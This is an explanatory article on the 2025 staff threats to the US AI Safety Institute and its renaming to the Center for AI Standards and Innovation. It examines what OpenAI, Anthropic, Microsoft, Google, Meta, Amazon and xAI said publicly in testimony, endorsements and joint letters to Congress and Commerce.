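# How frontier AI companies responded to the 2025 cuts and renaming of the US AI Safety Institute

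## What happened to the AI Safety Institute in 2025

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models and worked on standards for testing them. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement science and technical standards. In 2025, under President Trump, the institute lost its director and came close to losing most of its staff. On 3 June, the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its mandate.

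The institute could examine an unreleased model only if the company that built it agreed. This gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI an unusual stake in its fate. These companies are usually called frontier developers because they build the most capable general-purpose models. They could defend the institute, lobby for it in private, welcome the change or stay quiet. How to interpret their choice depends partly on how serious the threat to the institute was, and the events of 2025 turned out to be less drastic than first reported.

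### The institute before 2025

The US Department of Commerce announced the institute on 1 November 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the lead on AI safety across the government, especially on evaluating the most advanced models. Its other tasks included developing standards for marking AI-generated content, for instance by watermark, and providing test environments where researchers could study both emerging risks and "known impacts", according to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also listed algorithmic discrimination, privacy and cooperation with similar bodies abroad, such as the UK's.

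In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi, a NIST veteran, as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced its first testing agreements, voluntary memoranda under which OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms.

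The institute had very little money. NIST received $10 million to establish it in fiscal year 2024, when NIST's own budget fell by more than 10 percent, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Existing law allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million a year on the institute, according to a coalition letter to the House that Public Knowledge (2025) published in May 2025. Its funding was still small after the renaming. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the renamed center's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, part of which was a federal technology loan that predated the new name.

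The institute had no regulatory powers, so it could not order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and frequent critic of Biden-era AI policy, counted this in its favour in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a March 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional. He wanted the government to be able to measure whether AI systems could help malicious actors cause catastrophes, and thought an office that did this without regulating anyone should be kept and even given more money.

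The institute also had a weak legal basis because Congress had not established it in statute. It depended on the executive order, a second Biden directive on national security, and annual appropriations. A new president could revoke the first two without Congress.

### From the repeal to the threatened layoffs

Trump repealed the executive order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The order had required companies to share safety data on advanced AI systems with the government (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The repeal ended that requirement but did not abolish the institute (Meyer, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, 2025).

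A personnel memo from the same day looked far more dangerous for the institute. In it, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central human-resources agency, suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who have much weaker job protection than other federal workers. These are mostly people in their first year or two in a post, though a recent promotion or transfer can also put someone on probation. The institute was so new that virtually all of its staff were on probation, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional.

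Meanwhile, the institute and NIST were losing senior leaders. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute. On 30 January, Brookings (2025), the Washington research institution, announced that it had hired Tabassi, by then NIST's chief AI advisor, to start on 10 March. Kelly left on 5 February after a year as the institute's director. In a LinkedIn post that Insurance Journal quoted, she called the institute's future "bright" and its mission "vital to the future of AI innovation". She later took a job at Anthropic. Two weeks after she left, neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head.

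The administration also kept the institute out of the Paris AI summit on 10 and 11 February. *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (Reuters, 2025) reports, citing two people close to the planning, that the administration cancelled trips by institute staff and other Commerce and Homeland Security officials. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included White House science and technology officials Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan. Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Days later, the British government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, dropping "safety" from the name before the US did.

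Reports of planned dismissals at NIST then set off most of the public argument. On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* put the number at 497 people, about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and described the institute as "gutted". The breakdown Axios obtained included 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff of CHIPS for America, the programme that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and research, but gave no figure for the institute. The description "gutted" was based on a plan to dismiss every probationary employee at NIST, which would have removed nearly all the institute's staff.

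Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more guarded. Its reporters had heard that about 500 dismissals were planned and that some employees had already received verbal notice, but also that officials had not settled the final scope. They wrote that institute staff "could also face cuts". Any responses in the following days were therefore to cuts that were still being planned.

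It is uncertain whether anyone in the administration was targeting the institute. The cuts came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that was going after probationary workers in every agency. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) left open whether the institute was targeted for its subject or because many of its staff were easy to fire. Elon Musk, who led DOGE, also owned xAI, a frontier developer that had stayed out when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed up to help the institute with its guidelines a year earlier. Meyer reported both facts but gave no evidence that one explained the other.

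The administration was also divided. At his confirmation hearing a few weeks before, Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists and called the agency an "essential hub of knowledge". Some Republican senators resisted gutting NIST, according to Axios's *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025), while a spokesman for Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee that oversees Commerce, said the institute rested on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" By 27 February, when the article was published, Axios's sources thought that technical employees, including the institute's, might keep their jobs, and said that the institute's national-security work on frontier models was continuing.

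### What the institute lost

On Monday 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number planned. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same figures of 73 and 42 from its own sources. Neither outlet identified the posts of the other 31.

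Probably none of the 31 worked at the institute. Axios had reported in February that everyone there had technical expertise, so if that is right and no technical staff were among the 73, the institute lost nobody that day. This inference relies on anonymous sources at one news outlet, and "technical" may have been used loosely, since the institute's leadership had included a chief vision officer and a head of international engagement. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Ball wrote that month that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition", and Axios said in May that it had narrowly avoided major cuts.

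Court rulings complicated the 73 dismissals. In mid-March a federal judge in Maryland ordered several agencies, including NIST, to offer fired probationary employees their jobs back for the time being, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025). The White House appealed. A court eventually ruled the government-wide firings illegal but did not require agencies to reinstate many of those affected.

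| | Threatened, 19 February 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NIST employees dismissed | 497, or "roughly 500" | 73 on 3 March, with a temporary order to rehire |
| CHIPS staff | 57% of those on incentives, 67% of those on research | 42 people |
| AI Safety Institute | "Gutted", with no number given | Probably no dismissals |

NIST did shrink a great deal in 2025, but not through formal layoffs. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) used government personnel data to put the loss at 17 percent of the workforce. More than 700 people left during the year, well above the 497 in the February plan. About 80 of them took the administration's deferred-resignation offer, which paid people for some months after they agreed to quit. The data show no formal layoffs at NIST, and Kevin Stine, who runs its Information Technology Laboratory, also attributed the agency's losses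 to resignations and voluntary schemes (CyberScoop, *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026). His laboratory, which like the institute works on AI standards, lost about 89 people and had 289 left. Matthew Scholl, the head of its computer security division, was among those who left, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

These figures cover the parent agency, and there is no comparable count for the institute. Some of its staff probably left too, since AI evaluators can easily find better-paid work. The administration had also frozen federal hiring in January 2025. The freeze may have harmed the institute more than the dismissals did, because the institute was little more than a year old and still building its team.

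The documented losses are the institute's director, its former technology chief (who had already moved to a wider NIST role), its place at the Paris summit and the executive order behind it. The institute survived and kept its testing work and, as far as anyone has shown, nearly all of its staff. Companies that said nothing in late February were silent about a plan to destroy the office, but by mid-March they had much less to protest.

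### The new name and mandate

In early March, before the institute was renamed, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the members of the institute's consortium, the outside organisations that worked with it on guidelines. The new text instructed partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The administration had said it wanted to rid AI development of "ideological bias".

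The institute initially looked likely to keep the word "safety" in its name. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported on a draft press release that used that name. Under the draft plan, the office would have kept largely the same responsibilities, including international work. Five days later, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead.

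In his announcement, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick praised AI's potential and complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security". Innovators, he said, "will no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd description of the institute, which had never had the power to limit anyone. In an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, Paulo Carvao called the language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick promised in the same statement to hold AI systems to national security standards (Carvao (2025)). The statement then lists six tasks for the center in more sober terms. They keep it inside NIST and are compared below with the institute's earlier mission.

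| | Under Biden | From 3 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Evaluation of the most advanced models, under voluntary agreements | Unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements |
| Risks in view | Safety and security broadly, including discrimination and privacy | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
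| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Guidelines and voluntary standards, chiefly on security |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks and other forms of authentication | Not a listed task |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a listed task in 2023 | Their capabilities and spread, hidden backdoors, "malign foreign influence" |
| Other governments | Cooperation with allied safety institutes | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; US dominance of AI standards |
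| Role towards industry | "Primary" government contact for voluntary model testing | "Primary point of contact" for testing and joint research |

The role in the last row, industry's main contact in government, predates Trump's second term. Biden's national security directive had already made the institute the "primary" point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release, in wording that Axios quoted in February 2025. Lutnick kept the role and extended it to research on "harnessing" commercial AI as well as securing it. For frontier developers, this was perhaps the most valuable line in the document, since it gave them one expert office to deal with instead of several agencies with their own ideas about testing.

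Much of what disappeared had been part of the institute's mandate more than its actual work. Ball complained that critics in Washington blamed the institute for a concern with bias and misinformation that belonged to NIST at large. He knew of no institute publication that he would call "woke", and described its staff as people worried about catastrophic risk. By his account, removing discrimination from the mandate changed little for the testers. Watermarking is a harder case because Kelly had named it as a focus in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

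The word "demonstrable" could narrow the technical work itself. The safety-minded staff already cared about cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, so those examples changed little. But the word is a poorer fit for dangers that researchers expect and cannot yet demonstrate, like a future system that evades human control. Lutnick did not rule out such research ("such as" leaves the list open), but the new text gives a cautious manager a reason to avoid it.

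The institute's international role nearly reversed in 2025. In May 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* had announced a global network of safety institutes, and that August's testing agreements provided for the US and British institutes to give companies joint feedback. The 2025 mandate made the center an advocate against foreign regulation of American firms. This advocacy serves the commercial interests of the companies whose models the center evaluates, and it is an uncomfortable role for a body whose usefulness depends on its independence from them.

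Observers described the announcement differently. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from lawmakers and industry groups. The organisation had campaigned to save the office, so it had an incentive to say it had been saved. Carvao saw a move from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie's account holds up better on testing, but neither account goes far enough in describing the center's dealings with other governments.

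NIST still had no permanent head a week later, when slides it prepared for its advisory committee listed Craig Burkhardt as acting director (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 the administration renamed the institute again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its mandate barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

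## What the companies said in public

When layoffs threatened the institute in February 2025, Fortune and Axios quoted several critics of the layoffs but no frontier developer. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic praised its work by name between May and July, after the immediate danger had passed. OpenAI and Microsoft were answering a senator's question, and Anthropic was responding to a White House plan that supported testing by the renamed center.

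### Kelly's departure and the threatened layoffs

Elizabeth Kelly's departure as director on 5 February gave the companies a first chance to comment. OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely to do so, because the institute had reached its testing agreements with them under her leadership. Dastin's Reuters report on her exit quoted her LinkedIn post, and neither company seems to have commented. Little can be concluded from this, because companies rarely issue statements when an official leaves, and Insurance Journal noted that the new administration's plans for the institute were still unclear.

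The reports of 19 February gave the companies a much better reason to speak. Meyer's Fortune article the next day quoted the heads of three advocacy groups, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Axios also quoted Carson, along with two people who had worked at the Commerce Department under Biden. One of them, Jim Secreto, said that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would do best to keep and expand the technical staff. The following week The Hill, in a newsletter previewing a longer article, quoted Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. He compared the administration's talk of AI leadership to a Trojan horse hiding the dismantling of federal research support.

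Some of these critics were in effect arguing on the industry's behalf. Givens said that the institute coordinated work the whole industry needed and that eliminating it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Carson called the cuts "a gift to China". Green-Lowe was more concerned with catastrophic risks. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), he pointed out that most of the NIST experts who understood those risks were on probation because the government had only recently managed to recruit them from the private sector.

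The offices of five members of Congress declined to comment to Axios. They were Representative Jay Obernolte, who had said earlier that month that he would reintroduce a bill to rename the institute, and Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Chuck Schumer, who had led the Senate's bipartisan work on AI policy. NIST did not respond to Meyer or to Bloomberg Government.

Neither Meyer nor Axios mentions asking a developer for comment. Reporters usually note a refusal, as Axios did with the five offices, so nobody may have asked the companies. An executive could also have posted something that these reporters missed or did not use. The coverage includes no objection from the companies, but this does not establish that they were silent.

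A company that wanted to defend the institute publicly could probably have got into the news stories about the planned cuts. Reporters were collecting criticism of the plan, and a statement from OpenAI or Anthropic would have been bigger news than one from an advocacy group. The companies had 12 days between the first report and the dismissals of 3 March. It seems unlikely that any of the seven ran a public campaign in that time.

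### Altman and Smith before the Senate

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had to talk about NIST on 8 May, when they testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on American competitiveness in AI. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave also testified. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and some other industry leaders, who argued more forcefully than before against calls for regulation.

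Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made it harder to praise government testing. According to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he opened by attacking colleagues who wanted government guidance documents on best practice and a "testing regime" to guard against discrimination. He found the guidance documents Orwellian and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. He later told the witnesses that "standards" was often a code word for regulations.

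Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked all four witnesses for a yes or no: "Do we need NIST to set standards?" Altman replied, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three said yes.

Cantwell asked Altman about setting standards, while the institute's main work with OpenAI was testing models, so his answer may be less dismissive of NIST than it sounds. "Set" also suggests a government agency writing rules for industry. Her staff may have seen the problem. Their version of the exchange, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), replaces "to set" in the official transcript with "to support development of" in square brackets.

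Although Smith answered yes, he and Altman both wanted industry to work out standards before NIST adopted them. Smith added almost immediately that NIST is where standards "go to be adopted" and not necessarily where they originate. Altman later told Cruz that he was "nervous about standards being set too early", but had no objection to a government body adopting them once the industry had worked them out.

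They also opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Altman called the idea "disastrous" when Cruz asked about it. The institute had no such power, so this was not a criticism of it. Altman also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not sufficient, though he worried that policy could easily go too far. At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked about a ten-year pause on state AI laws or some other form of preemption. Smith answered that the federal government should be able to lead, especially on "product safety and pre-release reviews". The institute conducted pre-release reviews on a voluntary basis.

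The hearing also gives some idea of where NIST ranked among the companies' priorities. Senator Tim Sheehy asked each witness to say in five words or fewer what they needed from the government. Smith asked for more electricians and then for broader AI education. Altman answered, "Allow supply chain. Sensible policy." His prepared statement mentions neither NIST nor the institute. Its passage on safety concerns OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

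### What they put in writing

The written answers that followed are more useful because Cantwell asked both companies directly whether they supported the AI Safety Institute's work. Senators had until 15 May to send questions, and witnesses had until 29 May to reply.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had a "constructive partnership" with the institute on national security risks, and called this "a good model" for voluntary cooperation between government and industry, but he did not write "yes". His answer amounts to an endorsement, though more of the partnership and its voluntary character than of the institution. He also brought up the institute in response to two questions that were not about it. When Schatz asked whether OpenAI's board was responsible for having models tested before release, Altman mentioned the "productive partnership" with the institute. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked how Congress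 could expand the workforce that tests AI, he described the partnership again and added that it "relies on skilled technical experts on the government side".

That last remark is the closest he came to defending the staff. Altman did not mention that less than three months earlier the administration had been planning to dismiss nearly all of those experts. Cantwell had given him a chance to raise it. She introduced one group of questions by condemning "ill-conceived cuts" and warning against defunding NIST and other science agencies, then asked how OpenAI had benefited from working with three of them, including NIST. Altman wrote at length about the Energy Department's laboratories but did not mention NIST. When she asked about cuts to science funding, he praised publicly funded research without criticising the cuts.

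Smith answered more plainly, writing "yes" and saying that Microsoft supported the center's work. He used the center's new name, which Lutnick did not announce until 3 June, so he probably answered after the deadline. Altman used the old name and referred to an event of 5 May as "earlier this month", so he seems to have replied before the renaming.

Smith also suggested that Congress could help by "supporting and funding NIST", and repeated Microsoft's request, made in its March submission on the AI Action Plan, that the administration invest in the agency. In reply to Senator Todd Young, he warned that cuts to basic research, particularly in AI, could delay or even derail American progress. He did not mention the threatened dismissals at NIST.

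Both men explained what they would use NIST for, which makes it harder to dismiss their support as politeness:

| | Altman, OpenAI | Smith, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Better methods for measuring what models can do, and a common vocabulary for safety and security | Methods for checking whether evaluations are scientifically valid, and sets of evaluations for specific risks |
| Other countries | Harmonising different countries' rules for managing risk, so that American products can enter new markets | Bringing American views to international standards bodies |
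| New work | Technical standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on the internet | Guidance on using evaluations to speed up adoption |

Most of this work requires people who know how to test advanced AI, and NIST had gathered them at the institute. Altman and Smith also had commercial reasons for their requests, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A company that sells in many countries saves money if one set of tests satisfies several governments, and a federal evaluation may reassure customers.

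Written answers normally go through a company's lawyers and policy staff, so they are good evidence of its official position. They are weaker evidence of effort, because the companies were responding to senators' questions, and few people outside the committee were likely to read answers in the appendix of a hearing record. The audience may have affected the tone. Altman called NIST unnecessary at a hearing chaired by Cruz, and was warmer about the institute when writing to three Democrats.

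### The new name

Smith's answer to Cantwell is the clearest response to the renaming from a frontier developer, though he did not comment on the change itself. Oddly, he praised the center's efforts to "establish rigorous safety standards" just after Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name and most of the broader safety agenda from its mandate. Microsoft may have thought the change was cosmetic, but it is at least as likely that someone drafted the answer about the old institute and then updated the name.

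Any complaint from the seven companies about the loss of the word "safety" attracted little notice. Some indirect evidence suggests that industry had supported keeping the office. In the statement that MacKenzie published for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carson credited unnamed "industry groups", among others, with keeping the institute's core mission alive. He may have meant the trade associations that sent a joint letter in March, but a trade association's support does not commit each of its members.

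MacKenzie also presented the center as something the administration could claim as its own. He traced NIST's work on evaluating AI to Trump's first term and noted that the president's budget proposed to maintain funding for AI research. Carson said lawmakers' next task was to give the center enough resources and authority. Carvao (2025) took the opposite view of the renaming in an opinion piece dated 3 July, arguing that it marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

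The companies' quiet acceptance of the new name is poor evidence for either Carson's or Carvao's interpretation, because a frontier developer had little reason to object under either one. If Carson was right, testing would go on as before. If Carvao was right, the companies would keep a single technical office to deal with in Washington, while the government lost interest in broader forms of accountability that might eventually have become obligations.

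### The AI Action Plan

The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, backed the center's evaluations of frontier models for national security risks and its role in developing standards and evaluation tools. Anthropic published a response the same day that included the most explicit support for the center from any frontier developer in these months.

Anthropic was "glad" that the plan affirmed the center's work, looked forward to continuing a "close partnership" and encouraged the administration to "continue to invest in CAISI". Its reason was that AI systems were becoming more capable in areas relevant to biological weapons, and that the center had played a leading role in developing ways to test for this. Anthropic brought up the center and its funding without being asked, unlike Altman and Smith, who were answering questions about the center.

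The company also accepted the narrower mandate. It recommended that the center concentrate on "the most unique and acute national security risks", which is close to Lutnick's description of the job. The company did not mention the threatened layoffs or the change of name in its response. Its phrase "continue to invest" was tactful, since the administration had come close to removing most of the staff five months earlier.

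By July at least, Anthropic was prepared to criticise the administration publicly on matters it cared about. In the same response, it objected to the administration's decision to allow exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which it said would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance". It also repeated its opposition to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and said it would have liked more in the plan on transparency.

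The next day the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*, a selection of more than 50 endorsements. They came from groups as varied as chipmakers, think tanks, American Beverage and the Oil and Gas Workers Association. Four of the seven frontier developers were among the endorsers.

| Company | What the White House quoted | Any mention of testing |
|---|---|---|
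| Amazon | Support for consistent standards and "secure, responsible development" | No |
| Anthropic | Praise for the plan on infrastructure, federal adoption and security, with a call for strong export controls | Yes, "safety testing" |
| Meta | Competition with China, the "right regulatory environment" and Meta's own investments | No |
| xAI | The removal of regulatory barriers and "even faster innovation" | No |
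| Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Not on the list | |

Outside this group, only the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, clearly mentioned testing. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, welcomed the plan's support for the center's and NIST's work on standards and evaluation tools, and called this work a foundation for AI governance at home and cooperation abroad. Other technology associations on the list, including NetChoice and the Information Technology Industry Council, wrote about red tape, energy and exports.

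This list is an incomplete record of what the companies said. The White House shortened Anthropic's statement, cutting its entire passage on the center and its complaint about the H20. It may have shortened others too, so Amazon, Meta and xAI could have said more about testing than the White House used. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may have issued statements that it did not select. Whoever compiled the list apparently did not think a leading AI company's praise for the center was worth including, even though the White House's own plan supported the center.

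### Elon Musk's double role

Unlike every other executive, Musk led the cost-cutting drive that threatened the institute. He also owned xAI, which competed with the companies whose models the institute tested. Meyer reported that neither xAI nor Tesla, his car company, had joined the institute's consortium.

People at the time saw a possible motive for Musk in the institute's work with his rivals OpenAI and Anthropic. Fast Feed's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology Braces for Mass Firings*, an automated news summary, mentions concerns about him arising from that work. But neither Meyer nor Axios cites a document or source showing that Musk, or anyone working for him, singled out the institute, and neither quotes Musk or xAI on the subject.

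The staff's probationary status explains the threat better than a grudge would. The same plan would have removed most of the staff of the CHIPS programme, which had nothing to do with testing Musk's competitors. When NIST dismissed people in March, it probably spared the institute, which would be strange if Musk, who was leading the cuts, had wanted to destroy it. It is also unclear what xAI stood to gain, since its rivals would have lost a useful partner in government but also escaped some outside scrutiny before each release.

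None of this rules out hostility, since Musk could have been pleased to see the institute go without ever giving an instruction about it. His motive remains a guess, but his conflict of interest is on record, and it is a problem whether or not he acted on it.

Green-Lowe instead treated Musk as a possible ally. A week earlier Musk had made a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI, saying he wanted it to be a "safety-focused force for good" again. Green-Lowe reminded him of this and urged DOGE to keep NIST's AI experts. In May 2026 xAI agreed to let the center test its models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the center was working under Lutnick's mandate, so the agreement is weak evidence of what Musk thought of the institute in February 2025.

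Musk's double role may have mattered more for what other companies felt able to say. If OpenAI had attacked the cuts in February, it would have been attacking a competitor who was trying to take it over, and journalists would probably have covered its objection as part of that feud. Any company that criticised DOGE was also criticising a man with unusual influence over the government. That would have been a sensible reason to keep quiet, though no executive is on record giving it.

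### What silence can show

Fear of retaliation is only one possible explanation for the lack of public comment from companies in February. A company might also have been indifferent to the institute, agreed with the cuts, or thought a private call to the Commerce Department would achieve more than a press statement, and outsiders can't tell which of these reasons applied.

The companies' later statements suggest that they were neither indifferent to the institute nor in favour of the cuts. OpenAI and Microsoft executives had specific ideas about what NIST should do. The evidence against indifference is stronger for Anthropic, which asked for more investment without prompting. But all three companies could have valued the institute and still decided that it was not worth a public fight. Altman had stood beside Trump in January to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, and Smith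 wanted the administration to rewrite its limits on chip exports. Companies with requests of that size before the White House had good reason to choose their disputes with it carefully.

Anthropic's criticism of the H20 decision is evidence against the idea that fear kept it from saying anything critical. It does not show whether fear played a role in February, when Musk was still running DOGE and the administration had just begun mass dismissals. The risks of speaking may have looked quite different by July. Private contact is even harder to assess, because a company whose lobbying succeeded would have had no reason to publicize it.

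The public record contains much less from the other four companies. Meta, Amazon and xAI welcomed the Action Plan in terms that either a supporter or an opponent of the center could have used. Neither Fortune nor Axios quoted Google in February, and the company had no witness at the May hearing and is not on the White House's list. Its views are easier to find in what it wrote to the administration in March.

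## Joint letters before and after the change of government

On 21 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and 60 other organisations sent a joint letter asking Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute by law. xAI did not sign it. On 10 March 2025, eight organisations wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to warn him against downsizing NIST. No frontier developer signed this letter, and it does not mention the institute.

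Six companies signed the first letter and none signed the second, which was probably a retreat to some extent. But the first letter was easy to sign, and the second was addressed to a man whose administration had just considered dismissing nearly all the institute's staff.

### The October 2024 letter

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies, led the first letter, according to ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. The copy published by the Software & Information Industry Association, SIIA (2024), has 66 signatories, including Lockheed Martin, the National Retail Federation, Carnegie Mellon University and campaigners for stricter AI rules such as Encode Justice.

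The signatories wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, asking for a law before the end of the year to "codify and provide the resources for" an institute that would do research and test AI systems before release. Their main argument was that other countries were setting up safety institutes, and the US risked "letting other countries write the rules for this powerful technology". They also wanted "much needed certainty" about NIST's role. They did not discuss what might happen if a dangerous model went untested.

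Signing required very little sacrifice from the companies. Committees in both chambers had already advanced bipartisan bills, and the Senate version had Republican cosponsors, including Roger Wicker and Marsha Blackburn. More than 45 organisations had made a similar request in July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed that earlier letter, while Anthropic and Google joined in October. The letter is good evidence that six frontier developers wanted the institute to continue, but it is little evidence of what they would have given up for it.

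### A House bill without "safety" in the name

The October signatories supported two bills that gave the institute different names. The Senate bill kept "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The House bill, H.R. 9497, as introduced on 9 September 2024, would have established a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST (U.S. Congress, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, 2024).

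The House Science Committee amended the bill before approving it by voice vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. The bill's name seems not to have changed, since the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* still used it in November 2024. Part of the name, "advancement and reliability", is also a heading in a 2026 House bill, according to the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*.

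The frontier developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had individually endorsed the House bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists them as supporters, alongside ITI. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are not on that list, but they signed the October letter, which praised both bills and left Congress to reconcile them.

The companies did not protest in June 2025 when Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had accepted a name without the word nine months earlier, under a Democratic president and with no pressure from Trump, so they may never have cared much what the office was called. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they were afraid or had changed their minds about safety.

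The House bill dropped "safety" from the title but kept it almost everywhere else. The center's first purpose was to advance the measurement of AI "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thought the Senate bill's name for the center "somewhat preferable" because it matched those of similar bodies abroad, but judged the House bill's mission broader and more focused on safety.

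H.R. 9497 included demonstrable risks as one part of a longer agenda, directing NIST to support research on risks "across several timescales, including demonstrable safety risks". Lutnick later used the word "demonstrable" in describing the center's work, but his statement has no equivalent phrase about timescales. The bill also provided for collaboration with allies on testing and standards, and did not mention defending American companies from foreign regulation. A company could therefore have consistently supported the bill and disliked the 2025 mandate.

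The bill also offered the companies benefits unrelated to its name. It would have barred federal, state and local agencies from using information that a company shared with NIST under the bill to regulate that company. It would have given NIST no enforcement powers and required no company to share anything. The Senate bill would have protected confidential material from public disclosure. Codification would thus have made it harder for a hostile president to abolish the institute and for a more interventionist one to turn it into a regulator, and the six companies had good reason to want both protections.

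### The March 2025 letter

Congress passed neither bill before the change of government. The second letter came a week after NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. The full text is in i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025).

| | 21 October 2024 | 10 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 66 companies, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups | SIIA, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Policy, Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Engine, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, Internet Infrastructure Coalition, TechNet |
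| Frontier developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| Addressed to | Party leaders in the House and Senate | Lutnick, with a copy to the White House science office |
| Request | A law authorising the institute, with funding | A continuing "vital role" for NIST in AI, and no downsizing |
| Work defended | Research, and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" | Standards, voluntary frameworks, measurement science, international harmonisation |
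| Typical wording | "codify", "safety", "certainty" | "light-touch", "security-focused", "reshaped" |

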